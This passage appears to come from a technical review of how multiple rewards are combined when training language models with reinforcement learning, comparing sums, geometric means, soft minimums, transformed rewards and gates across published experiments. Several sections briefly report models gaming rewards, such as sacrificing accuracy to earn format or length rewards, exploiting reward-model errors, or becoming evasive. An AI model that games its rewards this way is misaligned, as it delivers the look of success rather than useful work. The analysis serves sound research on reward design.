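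Gao and colleagues write that the best point under a geometric mean naturally settles near the centre of the front. This holds for this family partly because its corners score exactly zero on one component, so their product is zero. But if the available replies score (0.9, 0.1), (0.25, 0.25) and (0.1, 0.9), either lopsided reply has a higher product (0.09) than the balanced one (0.0625).

In general, maximising a product is the same as maximising the sum of the scores' logarithms, because the log of a product is the sum of the logs. The argument with the sliding line therefore applies to a plot with logarithmic axes. There, $x^p + y^p = 1$ bulges outward for every positive $p$. The front with the three replies still dips, because the balanced reply falls short of (0.3, 0.3), the point halfway between the two ends on this plot.

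### The soft minimum

Products and geometric means need positive scores, but normalised scores are negative for every reply below the group's average. The product of −1 and −1 is 1, so a reply that scores −1 on both components would tie with one that scores 1 on both. Gao and colleagues therefore use the geometric mean with GRPO, where their scores lie between 0 and 1, and a *soft minimum* with GDPO, where the scores are normalised.

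Montero and colleagues define the soft minimum of the normalised scores $Z_1, \dots, Z_N$ as

$$A = -\frac{1}{k}\ln\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{-kZ_j}\right)$$

As $k$ approaches 0, the formula approaches the mean. As $k$ grows, the lowest score has by far the largest exponential, so the formula approaches the minimum. For scores of 0.5 and −0.5 with $k = 1$, the average of $e^{-0.5}$ and $e^{0.5}$ is 1.128, so the result is $-\ln 1.128 \approx -0.12$, which lies between the minimum of −0.5 and the mean of 0.

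The slopes are the *softmax* weights

$$w_j = \frac{e^{-kZ_j}}{\sum_\ell e^{-kZ_\ell}}$$

which always add up to 1. In the example, the weaker component gets 73% of the weight and the stronger one 27%. Gao and colleagues say that this kind of formula makes the model attend exclusively to the weakest property, but that is true only for large $k$, and their own training formula uses $k = 1$. (Their version also omits the division by $N$, which lowers every reply's result by the same amount and leaves the ranking alone.) With $k = 5$, the weaker component would get 99%.

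With $N$ components, the soft minimum can exceed the true minimum by as much as $\ln(N)/k$, so the number of components also matters. The longest rubrics that Montero and colleagues use have 17 criteria, which makes this limit 1.4 standard deviations at $k = 2$. A single failure among many successes therefore gets a much smaller penalty than it would under a true minimum.

### A penalty for uneven scores

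Montero and colleagues also show that for small $k$ the soft minimum is approximately the mean minus a penalty for variance. Write each score as $Z_j = \mu + \delta_j$, where $\mu$ is the mean of the reply's scores. The deviations $\delta_j$ average zero, and their squares average $\sigma^2$, the variance across components. Taking $\mu$ out of the logarithm gives

$$A = \mu - \frac{1}{k}\ln\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_j e^{-k\delta_j}\right)$$

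For small $k\delta_j$, $e^{-k\delta_j}$ is about $1 - k\delta_j + k^2\delta_j^2/2$. The middle term averages out, which leaves $1 + k^2\sigma^2/2$ inside the logarithm. Since $\ln(1+y)$ is about $y$ when $y$ is small,

$$A \approx \mu - \frac{k}{2}\sigma^2$$

For the scores 0.5 and −0.5, the approximation gives −0.125 instead of −0.120. It gets worse as the scores move apart. These are the results for scores of $d$ and $-d$ with $k = 1$:

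| $d$ | Soft minimum | Mean minus variance penalty | True minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.12 | −0.125 | −0.5 |
| 1 | −0.43 | −0.50 | −1 |
| 2 | −1.33 | −2.00 | −2 |
| 3 | −2.31 | −4.50 | −3 |

When $d$ is greater than $2/k$, the approximation falls below even the lowest score. Montero and colleagues use this crossover as a rough guide to the size of $k$. It came to about 4.4 in their rubric runs, and they kept $k$ at 2 or below for medicine so that several weak components would share the weight.

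They also tested the variance penalty as a reward in its own right. Besides losing accuracy, it can lower the reward when one score improves and the other stays the same. With a penalty of one times the variance, a reply with scores of 0.5 and −0.5 gets −0.25. If the first score rises to 1.5, the mean rises by 0.5 but the variance rises by 0.75, so the reward drops to −0.50. The soft minimum with the matching $k$ of 2 rises from −0.22 to −0.16, because it always gives both scores positive weight.

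An earlier formula, also called "soft max-min", has this defect too. Williams (2024), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, defines it as the sum of the scores multiplied by softmax weights, without the logarithm. At temperature 1, the scores (1, 0) give 0.27 and the better scores (3, 0) give only 0.14, because the weight on the first score shrinks faster than the score grows. Williams states that the output of a combining formula should move in only one direction as each score rises, but neither this formula nor the variance penalty listed with it meets this condition.

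### Transforming scores before adding them

A developer can keep the sum but transform the scores first, so that a low score reduces the sum a lot and a high one adds little. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) derives such a transformation for reward models that learn from pairs of replies. These models predict the probability that people prefer the first reply by applying the sigmoid function $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ to the first reply's score minus the second's.

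Wang and colleagues call a reply good if people would prefer it to a chosen reference reply with score $r^{\text{ref}}$. The transformed reward is the log of the probability of that:

$$u = \ln \sigma(r - r^{\text{ref}})$$

Under a KL penalty, the best policy multiplies each reply's starting probability by $e^{u/\beta}$, which here is the probability of being good raised to the power $1/\beta$. When a reply has to be good on several properties, adding the transformed rewards multiplies the probabilities that it is good on each one. If the judgements are independent for a given prompt and reply, the product is the probability that the reply is good on all of them, so the sum acts as a logical "and".

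Their example compares two replies. The first has a 0.9 probability of being good on each of two properties, and the second has probabilities of 0.45 and 0.99. The raw scores are log-odds, $\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$ for a probability $q$, and they add up to 4.39 in both cases, so the replies tie under an ordinary sum. The products of the probabilities are 0.81 and 0.45, so with β = 1, training on the transformed sum favours the first reply by a factor of 1.8.

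The independence assumption is necessary because separate reward models don't measure how often a reply passes both tests at once. In this example the assumption doesn't change the ranking, because the first reply is good on both counts with a probability of at least 0.8 and the second with at most 0.45, however the judgements are related. When two replies are closer, the assumption can reverse their order. If a reply has a probability of 0.6 on each property, the product is 0.36, but the true probability of passing both is 0.6 if the same people approve of it on both counts.

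C-MORAL's reward is nearly the same. For a property $v$ that needs improving, Gao and colleagues use the score $\sigma(\alpha(v - T))$, where $T$ is the target and $\alpha$ is about 5 divided by the required improvement. For a property that should stay as it is, they multiply two sigmoids, one for each edge of the permitted range. They then take the geometric mean of all the scores. The log of a geometric mean is the average of the logs, so this ranks molecules exactly as a sum of log-sigmoid rewards would, with the target in place of the reference reply.

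Suppose a molecule needs two properties improved and a third kept unchanged. One edit improves the first property by twice the required amount and leaves the other two unchanged. A second edit brings the first two properties exactly to their targets. The scores are about (0.993, 0.007, 0.987) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.987). Both edits have an arithmetic mean of 0.66, but their geometric means are 0.19 and 0.63.

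Economists have their own version of such curves. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, start from the Inada conditions, a set of assumptions about how much satisfaction people get from a good such as bread. More bread is always better, but each extra piece adds less, and the first crumbs matter enormously to someone who is starving. A standard curve with these properties is

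$$U(c) = \frac{c^{1-\gamma} - 1}{1-\gamma}$$

which becomes $\ln c$ when $\gamma = 1$. Adding up $U(r_j)$ over the components ranks replies in the same order as the power mean of order $1 - \gamma$. So $\gamma = 0$ corresponds to the arithmetic mean, $\gamma = 1$ to the geometric mean and $\gamma = 2$ to the harmonic mean.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues use a modified version, which replaces a score $r$ with $U(r - \tau + 1)$ above a threshold $\tau$ and with $b(r - \tau)$ below it. They settled on $\tau = 0$, $b = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$, and transformed only the harmlessness score. A harmlessness score of 2 then adds 1.1 to the total instead of 2, and a score of −2 subtracts 4 instead of 2.

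The straight part violates the Inada conditions because its slope stays at 2 however low the score falls. Two extra points of helpfulness therefore always make up for one more point of harm below the threshold. The log-sigmoid curve has a similar weakness. It is almost straight far below the reference, so the transformed sum behaves like an ordinary sum in that range. For example, two replies can have the same raw total when one is balanced and the other has scores six points apart. At β = 1, the transformed sum favours the balanced reply by a factor of 1.8 if that reply is three points above both references, but by a factor of only 1.1 if it is five points below both. The "and" is therefore weakest when the policy scores badly on every reward, as it often does at the start of training.

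These curves only rescale and shift a component that is always 0 or 1, because they can only replace those two values with two others. If every component gets the same curve, GRPO's normalisation cancels the change completely. Pass-or-fail rewards therefore have to be combined using an actual product or minimum, which are identical in this case because both give a reply 1 if it passes everything and 0 otherwise.

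### Whether adding is harmful depends on the scale

Montero and colleagues give an identity that puts the case against sums in a different light:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_j Z_j = \ln\left(\prod_j e^{Z_j}\right)^{1/N}$$

The mean of the scores is the log of the geometric mean of their exponentials. Scores of 0.5 and −0.5, for example, have exponentials of 1.65 and 0.61, whose geometric mean is 1, and the log of 1 is 0. GDPO's plain average, which tolerates failures on one component, is therefore also a geometric mean, the formula that Gao and colleagues recommend against such failures. (The soft minimum is the log of the power mean of order $-k$ on the same exponentials.)

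So it makes little sense to call addition harmful without saying what is being added. The two replies from Wang and colleagues' example show how much the scale matters:

| What the developer adds | Probabilities 0.9 and 0.9 | Probabilities 0.45 and 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 4.39 | 4.39 |
| Probabilities | 1.80 | 1.44 |
| Logs of probabilities | −0.21 | −0.81 |

Converting the log-odds to probabilities is enough to favour the balanced reply here, because a probability can't exceed 1 and the 0.99 can therefore rise by at most 0.01.

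The rules also respond differently to changes in a component's scale. Adding a constant to one component never changes how an arithmetic mean ranks replies, but multiplying that component by a constant can. With a geometric mean, adding a constant can change the ranking, but multiplying by a positive constant never does. Williams lists this *scale invariance* among the geometric mean's theoretical advantages. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) multiplies a correctness check by a second network's score, and lists as a benefit that the product needs no coefficient to balance the two. With a minimum, either change can alter the ranking.

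Rescaling a reward doesn't change how the geometric mean ranks replies, but moving its zero point can, so the developer has to choose the zero point with care. On a scale from 0 to 1, the geometric mean ranks (0.4, 0.4) above (0.9, 0.1), by 0.40 to 0.30. If the developer adds 1 to every score, the same replies score (1.4, 1.4) and (1.9, 1.1), and the lopsided one ranks higher, by 1.45 to 1.40. The larger the constant added, the more the geometric mean behaves like a plain average.

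In the log-sigmoid sum, the reference reply sets the zero point for each reward. Wang and colleagues adjust this reference instead of using weights. If the reference for one property is lower, replies satisfy that property sooner, so training concentrates on the others. When training for helpfulness alone, they set the reference so that 15% of the starting model's replies exceeded it. When training for helpfulness and harmlessness together, which is harder, they lowered it so that about a quarter did.

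Normalisation automatically sets the zero point at the group's average. A soft minimum of normalised scores therefore balances how good a reply is relative to its group, rather than its actual quality. If all 16 replies to a prompt are dangerous, the least dangerous still gets a good safety score. The formula may also heavily penalise a reply for being slightly less safe than the rest, even when all 16 are safe.

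Weights can also backfire when the reward is the minimum of the weighted scores. If the scores are positive, doubling the weight on safety doubles the safety score, which makes it less likely to be the lowest and so less likely to set the reward. With normalised scores, where low scores are negative, a larger weight pushes low safety scores further below zero and makes them more likely to set the reward, as intended.

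Two formulas that rank replies identically can still train a policy differently, because GRPO uses the sizes of the gaps between rewards. Suppose four replies have geometric means of 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.0001. Their advantages are 1.07, 0.53, 0.00 and −1.60. If the developer uses the logs of the geometric means as rewards, the advantages become 0.64, 0.58, 0.50 and −1.73. The disastrous reply now accounts for most of the spread in rewards, so the update hardly distinguishes the best reply from the third best.

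### When nothing passes, and when the judge is wrong

A product is zero whenever any component is zero. If one component is zero for every reply in a group, all the rewards are equal and all the advantages are zero, so the policy learns nothing from that prompt, even about the other components. Suppose each reply has a 10% chance of passing each of two independent tests. In a group of 16 replies, there is an 81% chance that at least one passes the first test, but only a 15% chance that at least one passes both.

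Conflicting components make this worse. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics problems with one reward for a correct answer and a second, deliberately flawed one for a negative answer. The correct answer is negative in only about 5% of the problems. On the rest, no reply can earn both rewards, so the minimum is always zero and does not reward correct answers.

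Scores that are close to zero but not equal cause less trouble, because GRPO's division by the standard deviation enlarges small differences. This is a practical reason to use sigmoid scores, which never reach zero. But if the small differences are noise, the division enlarges the noise too.

Rules that emphasise the lowest score also give more influence to a badly measured component, since a low score may reflect a poor reply or a mistaken judge. Montero and colleagues tested this on a 3-billion-parameter model by randomly flipping a judge's verdicts on one rubric criterion. When they flipped half the verdicts, which reduced the criterion to pure chance, its weight rose from 0.92 to 2.10 times an equal share under the true minimum and from 1.01 to 1.19 under their soft minimum. Under a plain mean it would have stayed at 1. They detected no effect on the final test scores, but their errors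 were independent from one reply to the next. If a judge consistently marked down a certain kind of reply, the policy could learn to avoid it, and a minimum would reward this especially strongly.

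## Do balanced rewards give better results in training?

In most published comparisons, models trained on a balanced reward did better than models trained on a plain sum. But few of these experiments changed only how the rewards were combined, and some found almost no difference. The strongest evidence comes from a set of medical experiments with repeated runs and from a test that involved no training.

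### Editing drug molecules

Gao and colleagues ran a molecule-editing experiment in which each task involved three to five properties, such as drug-likeness and the risk of causing mutations. An edit succeeded if it improved every deficient property by a set amount and kept the others within a narrow band. The researchers started from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model already trained on example edits, and tested each version on 500 molecules for each of five tasks.

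| Training | Success | Similarity to original molecule |
|---|---|---|
| No RL | 33.7% | 0.58 |
| GRPO, arithmetic mean | 24.2% | 0.35 |
| GRPO, geometric mean | 39.7% | 0.58 |
| GRPO, geometric mean of S-curve scores | 48.9% | 0.59 |
| GDPO, arithmetic mean | 9.5% | 0.28 |
| GDPO, soft minimum | 37.3% | 0.57 |
| GDPO, soft minimum of S-curve scores | 47.0% | 0.59 |

The table has no row for the arithmetic mean of S-curve scores, so it can't separate the effect of the combining rule from that of the scaling. The S-shaped curves correct two faults in the raw scores. One property, a measure of fat solubility, has a much wider range than the others. Raw scores also have no band, so they can keep rewarding changes to a property meant to stay the same. An arithmetic mean of the corrected scores might have worked well too.

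Gao and colleagues also don't explain how they turned the raw values into positive scores when comparing the two means under GRPO. A geometric mean needs positive scores, but the fat-solubility measure can be negative, and the model has to lower some properties, such as toxicity. If Gao and colleagues shifted or clipped the raw values, the comparison changed the scores as well as the type of mean.

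The two GDPO runs without S-curves are easier to interpret, because a soft minimum works with negative numbers. Normalisation had already removed the differences in scale, so the rise in success from 9.5% to 37.3% with the soft minimum is good evidence that the rule mattered for these scores. However, 37.3% is only slightly above the success rate before RL, so the soft minimum mainly prevented damage. Most of the improvement over the starting model came with the S-curves.

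Gao and colleagues also credit the balanced rules with preventing the implicit sacrifice of the molecule's core structure, since similarity recovered from 0.35 to 0.58. But their reward formula has no term for similarity, so high scores on other properties can't have offset a low similarity score. The arithmetic mean may instead have moved the policy further from its starting point.

The reported results include no repeated runs or error bars, so we don't know how much they would vary between training runs. With 2,500 test molecules, the sampling error is about one percentage point, so the choice of molecules can't explain the large gaps. The evaluation also inflates every method's success rate, because the model proposed 20 edits per molecule and the evaluation counted a success if any of them worked. The same programs supplied the reward and judged success.

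Success also rose from 24.4% to 39.5% on five tasks that Gao and colleagues call "out-of-domain". However, these five were apparently among the ten tasks in their RL training set, which had 10,000 molecules for each task.

### Answering medical questions

Montero and colleagues repeated their main experiment with five random seeds. They trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on 20,000 medical prompts, with GPT-4o mini marking each reply against 5 to 17 rubric criteria. They tested the models on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical questions with separate rubrics. Training lasted 300 steps, and they tested a saved copy of the model every 50 steps. The table gives the average scores of each run's best and final copies.

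| Reward | 3B best | 3B final | 7B best | 7B final | 14B best | 14B final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One overall score from the judge | 0.167 | 0.072 | 0.196 | 0.160 | 0.242 | 0.143 |
| Weighted sum | 0.179 | 0.064 | 0.213 | 0.035 | 0.232 | 0.039 |
| Mean of normalised scores (GDPO) | 0.178 | 0.111 | 0.192 | 0.022 | 0.207 | 0.042 |
| Mean minus variance penalty | 0.172 | 0.023 | 0.215 | 0.160 | 0.222 | 0.153 |
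| Hard minimum | 0.180 | 0.136 | 0.190 | 0.041 | 0.243 | 0.157 |
| Soft minimum | 0.180 | 0.154 | 0.214 | 0.152 | 0.254 | 0.217 |

At 14 billion parameters, the soft minimum's best checkpoints averaged 0.254 on HealthBench, against 0.207 for GDPO. The gap was much larger at the end of training, at 0.217 against 0.042. Both differences are large compared with the variation between seeds. The soft minimum scored higher even though HealthBench adds up points for the criteria a reply meets, which allows meeting some criteria to make up for missing others.

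Most of the soft minimum's advantage came from avoiding a decline late in training. At 3 billion parameters, the two methods' best copies performed almost equally well, and at 7 billion the soft minimum's best copies did no better than the weighted sum's. At these sizes, a developer who stopped training at the right moment would have lost little by using a weighted sum, but would have needed a test like HealthBench to know when to stop.

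Compensation is unlikely to be the whole reason for the decline. A hard minimum allows no compensation, yet at 7 billion parameters it finished at 0.041, barely above GDPO. The single overall score, for which the judge weighed the criteria itself and gave one number, did well without any special formula. At 7 billion parameters it finished slightly above the soft minimum, and at 14 billion the difference between its best copies and the soft minimum's was small enough to be chance.

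The scores on HealthBench's separate qualities do show an imbalance. The best 7-billion-parameter models trained with GDPO averaged 43.1% for communication quality but 12.3% for completeness. In a single-run comparison, the soft minimum improved completeness, accuracy and awareness of context but lost some communication quality and instruction following, as one would expect from a balanced reward.

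### How much depends on k and the weights

Montero and colleagues tried 11 settings of the soft minimum's parameter, $k$, on the 7-billion-parameter model, with one run each. These are some of the results:

| Setting of $k$ | Best score | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Constant at 1 | 0.194 | 0.015 |
| Constant at 5 | 0.241 | 0.095 |
| Constant at 10 | 0.202 | 0.010 |
| Rising from 0.5 to 2 | 0.230 | 0.204 |
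| Rising from 1 to 2 | 0.143 | 0.000 |

They chose the schedule from 0.5 to 2 because it had the highest final score. Over five seeds, its final score averaged only 0.152, a drop that is common when researchers pick the best of several noisy runs. They also chose it using HealthBench, which they later used to compare the methods, and GDPO had no equivalent setting to tune. The results at 3 and 14 billion parameters are a fairer test, since those models used the schedule unchanged.

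GDPO may also have done worse because it gave essential and optional rubric points equal weight. Each criterion has a priority, such as 1.0 for an essential point and 0.3 for an optional one, but normalising a pass-or-fail criterion cancels this weight. In one exploratory run, applying the weights after normalisation raised GDPO's final score from 0.026 to 0.213, just above the soft minimum's 0.204 in the same set of runs. GDPO's best score, also 0.213, was still below the soft minimum's best of 0.230.

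The missing weights might therefore explain much of GDPO's decline, but the plain weighted sum kept its weights and still collapsed in the five-seed experiment. That experiment did not include a weighted version of GDPO, which would be the most informative comparison for the soft minimum. Adding the weights to the soft minimum in the same way made it worse, with final scores of 0.106 or less in three runs.

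### Tool calling and science questions

The soft minimum made little difference when Montero and colleagues trained models to call tools, again with one reward for correctness and one for format. Accuracy on a standard test over five runs was as follows:

| Model | GRPO | GDPO | Soft minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 70.4% | 71.9% | 71.9% |
| 3 billion parameters | 80.3% | 80.7% | 80.4% |

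Scores varied by about 0.4 points from run to run. The smaller model learned the correct format sooner with the soft minimum, but its final calls were no more accurate. This is plausible because a correct call can also have the correct format, so once a model has learned both, there is no trade-off left for a balanced reward to change.

They also trained models on science rubrics and tested them on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice questions. At 14 billion parameters, the best checkpoints scored 40.4% with a weighted sum, 39.4% with GDPO and 38.4% with the soft minimum. By the end of training, the order had reversed, with the soft minimum at 38.4%, GDPO at 37.4% and the weighted sum at 33.8%. These results don't favour any method, because each figure comes from a single run and has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The science runs used the schedule from 1 to 2, which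 had ended at 0.000 in medicine, so the best setting may depend on the subject.

### What happens when a judge is unreliable

Purely random verdicts had roughly doubled a criterion's weight under the hard minimum but raised it only slightly under the soft one. Montero and colleagues also tested milder errors. When they flipped a quarter of the verdicts, the criterion received 1.7 times an equal share of the weight under the hard minimum and 1.1 times under the soft one. When a harsh judge failed a quarter of the replies that should have passed, the criterion received only 1.17 times an equal share under the hard minimum and 1.06 times under the soft one.

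In all these tests, HealthBench scores changed by less than 0.01, too little to distinguish from chance. However, the errors affected only one of the rubric's several criteria.

The soft minimum's resistance to noise also gives developers less control over the influence of a criterion they know is unimportant or unreliable. When the researchers deliberately reduced the weight of the same criterion to 0.2, its share fell to 0.30 times an equal share under the hard minimum but only to 0.83 times under the soft minimum.

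### Earlier tests of transformed rewards

In 2024, Wang and colleagues tested their log-sigmoid rewards on a small version of Google's PaLM 2, using one reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. They compared the sum of the transformed rewards with the best of nine weighted sums of the raw scores. This is a stronger comparison than one that uses only equal weights.

One test involved no training. The starting model generated up to 191 replies to each prompt, and the combined reward was used to select one. A reply counted as a success if a separate, larger reward model scored it above the starting model's median on both qualities. The transformed sum selected successful replies more often than the best weighted sum did, and the two scores of the replies it selected were usually closer together. Training can't have caused this difference, because only the selection rule changed.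 However, success required a high score on both qualities, so the measure favoured a reward designed to require both.

The transformed sum also did better in RL, especially once the policy had moved far from the starting model. Part of this gain was unrelated to balance, since the same transformation improved training on helpfulness alone or harmlessness alone, where there was no second reward to sacrifice. The transformation gives little extra reward for very high scores, which reduces the incentive to exploit a reward model's errors.

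Maura-Rivero and colleagues used their economic curve to train Gemma 2B, a small Google model. A larger model compared its replies with those of a model trained on a plain sum of the rewards. Leaving out ties, the larger model rated the replies from the curve-trained model better 75% of the time for harmlessness and 52% for helpfulness. More than half of the harmlessness comparisons were ties.

Their other runs cast doubt on the explanation. When they removed the extra penalty for low harmlessness scores, the model became so evasive that it won only 7% of the helpfulness comparisons, even though a smaller penalty for harm should make evasion less attractive.

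The 2025 version of the paper includes a more revealing test, in which Maura-Rivero and colleagues transformed the helpfulness reward instead of the harmlessness one. In some runs they set $\gamma = 0$ and $b = 1$, which reduces their formula to $r - \tau$ both above and below the threshold. The transformation then just subtracts $\tau$ from every reward, so it can't change which policy is best.

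With $\tau = -3$, this setting still won 75% of the harmlessness comparisons and 52% of the helpfulness ones, the same as the main result. With $\tau = -5$, it won 47% and 57%. The differences may come from chance variation between runs, or from the second network that predicts rewards during training, which has to adjust to the added constant. Either way, a gain of this size doesn't show that the curve worked.

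### OpenAI's product of helpfulness and safety

OpenAI used a product of two rewards to train GPT-5 on prompts that raise safety concerns. As Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, explain, the reward for a reply is

$$r = h \times s$$

where $h$ is helpfulness and $s$ is safety, both from 0 to 1. A serious violation of OpenAI's rules has a safety score of 0, so the reply earns nothing however helpful it is. A model can also earn a high helpfulness score without answering the question directly, for example by explaining why it won't answer and suggesting a safe alternative.

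The earlier method taught models either to comply fully or to refuse. To compare it with the new method, the researchers trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers compared the two models' replies to prompts about illicit behaviour, drawn from a sample of 2,000. They rated 90% of the new model's replies safe, against 87% of the old model's. They found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the old one in 30%, with the rest ties. The share of replies with the worst safety rating was a third lower for the new model.

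On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the two models were equally safe by an automated measure, and the new one scored about half a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. But the new model was slightly less safe on openly malicious requests about illicit behaviour, although its unsafe replies were generally less harmful.

This is good evidence for the whole method, but it doesn't isolate the product. The new method also used different examples in the fine-tuning before RL, and the old one didn't add helpfulness and safety together. A sum might have worked as well. Consider three possible replies to a dangerous request:

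| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Refusal with safe alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.6 |

The sum and the product rank the replies in the same order. The refusal with alternatives ranks first because indirect help counts toward the helpfulness score. Using the product would make more difference if the best safe reply were less helpful. If a refusal had a helpfulness score of 0, it would tie with the full instructions under the sum, and both would score 0 under the product.

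### When a softer rule might not be enough

A balanced reward can still favour the easier component. Li and colleagues study this with a simple model in which a policy learns to choose between two behaviours. For example, the policy might either guess the answer to a mathematics problem or try to solve it, with one reward for being correct and another for being brief. A guess is always brief and is correct 10% of the time. An attempt to solve it is both correct and brief 10% of the time, correct but long 81% of the time, and wrong and long 9% of the time.

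| Reward | Average for guessing | Average for attempting |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.550 | 0.505 |
| Soft minimum, $k = 1$ | 0.442 | 0.408 |
| Soft minimum, $k = 5$ | 0.224 | 0.211 |
| Product or hard minimum | 0.100 | 0.100 |

Guessing scores higher under the mean because being brief always succeeds, while trying to be correct sometimes fails. The soft minimum narrows the gap but doesn't reverse it. Li and colleagues prove that an idealised version of GRPO, with no randomness and no KL penalty, ends up always choosing the easier behaviour in this model. The result holds from any starting point and for any rule for combining the two rewards that treats them alike, never gives a lower score when one of them rises, and gives a higher score for one success than for none.

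These conditions cover a soft minimum of the raw scores and also a geometric mean of S-curve scores, since those scores never reach zero. They exclude a true product or hard minimum of pass-or-fail rewards, which gives no reward for a single success. In the example, that removes the incentive to guess but only makes attempting equally good, not better.

The example assumes that a guess is as likely as an attempt to be both correct and brief. In practice, attempts may produce such replies more often, and multiplying the rewards would then favour attempts. Montero and colleagues apply their soft minimum after normalising each reward, which the theorem doesn't cover. Even so, the example shows that a smooth balanced rule can reduce the advantage of an easy reward without removing it.

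### Better by which measure?

Whether a balanced result is better also depends on how researchers score it. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics problems with rewards for accuracy, format and length. They compared an equally weighted sum with one whose weights shift during training towards the rewards that lag behind. The table below shows scores out of 100, averaged over three sets of test problems. The last two columns give the geometric mean and minimum of those averages.

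| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 | 43.2 | 25.6 |
| Equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 | 69.3 | 37.5 |
| Shifting weights | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 | 66.6 | 60.7 |

The model trained with equal weights lost a third of its accuracy, but it has the highest arithmetic mean and even the highest geometric mean. The model trained with shifting weights does better only on accuracy and on the minimum. Most people would still prefer the second model, because a mathematics model that gives wrong answers in the right format is of little use. But that preference depends on a judgement about the importance of accuracy that was not reflected in the equal weights.

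The same equal weights did not damage DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base in this way. It was a weaker model that had not yet learned to follow instructions. Its accuracy rose from 8.5% to 15.9% with equal weights and to 18.6% with shifting weights, and the two versions had almost the same arithmetic mean.

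## Can the sum be kept and the sacrifice avoided?

A developer can often keep the weighted sum and avoid a sacrifice, but usually has to specify more than a fixed set of weights. The clearest evidence is for gates, which count one reward only when another has passed a threshold. Other methods adjust the weights during training until the average scores meet a target, but a policy can meet that target and still give some very bad replies.

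### Lowering a weight

The simplest remedy is to reduce the weight on the dominant reward. Liu and colleagues tried this in their mathematics experiment with DeepSeek-R1-7B, keeping the weight on correctness at 1 and lowering the weight on staying within 4,000 tokens. The results on AIME were as follows.

| Length weight | GRPO accuracy | GRPO over limit | GDPO accuracy | GDPO over limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
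| 1.00 | 50.2% | 2.1% | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| 0.75 | 51.2% | 2.5% | 54.4% | 1.5% |
| 0.50 | 52.1% | 2.3% | 53.8% | 0.8% |
| 0.25 | 53.3% | 4.9% | 54.7% | 3.9% |

Halving the weight barely changed how often the model exceeded the limit, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. Accuracy rose slightly as the weight fell, but AIME has only 30 problems, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

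Liu and colleagues attribute this to the length reward being much easier to earn, but the relative weight of the two rewards may also explain it. Suppose the model solves a problem 60% of the time with a long reply and 20% of the time with a short one. With a length weight of $w$, the long reply earns 0.6 on average and the short one earns $0.2 + w$. The short reply therefore scores higher at any weight above 0.4, including 0.5. In general, the plain sum is higher on average for a short reply whenever brevity lowers the chance of a correct answer by less than $w$.

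A weight of 0.25 may look like a strong preference for correctness, but it still allows the model to give up almost 25 percentage points of accuracy to stay within the limit. The average loss on AIME was about five points under GRPO with equal weights, so a much smaller weight might have been needed. Liu and colleagues didn't test one. (GDPO normalises the rewards before weighting them, so its exact thresholds are different.)

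### Paying for brevity only when the answer is right

Liu and colleagues then added a *gate*, so that a reply earned the length reward only if its answer was also correct. Writing $c$ for correctness and $\ell$ for meeting the length limit, each 0 or 1, the total reward is

$$R = c + w\,c\,\ell$$

This is still a sum, but one of its terms is a product. A short wrong answer now earns nothing. In the example above, the short reply earns $0.2(1+w)$ on average, which is only 0.4 even at a weight of 1, so the long reply earns more. At that weight, the gated reward favours the short reply only if it is more than half as likely to succeed as the long one. At a weight of 0.25, the short reply must be more than 80% as likely to succeed.

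| Length weight, with gate | GRPO accuracy | GRPO over limit | GDPO accuracy | GDPO over limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 53.3% | 29.2% | 57.7% | 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 55.5% | 38.3% | 56.0% | 31.9% |
| 0.50 | 56.5% | 43.8% | 57.7% | 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 56.8% | 51.2% | 57.7% | 32.8% |

With GDPO and a weight of 1, the gate raised AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, but over-length replies also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. The trained model was still slightly more accurate than the original, which scored 55.4%, and far more concise. Across all five test sets, average accuracy rose from 68.8% to 70.4%. The gate also prevented the large early drop in correctness that occurred when the model could earn the length reward for wrong answers.

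Liu and colleagues say that the looser length limit did not meaningfully improve GRPO's accuracy. That was true at a weight of 1, where its average over the five test sets stayed at 68.3%. But with a gate and a weight of 0.25, GRPO averaged 70.6%, slightly above GDPO's result at a weight of 1. In that comparison, 20.2% of GRPO's replies were over the limit, compared with 4.9% of GDPO's.

They also say the weights worked more predictably once the gate was in place. On AIME, each reduction in the weight did increase the share of over-length replies, but with GDPO almost all of the increase came between weights of 1 and 0.75.

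A gate works well here because a program can check the answer and correctness clearly matters more than length. It works less well if the model rarely passes the gate, because the second reward then has almost no effect. If every answer in a group is wrong, every gated total is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. If a judge scores the first reward, its mistakes also affect which answers can earn the second.

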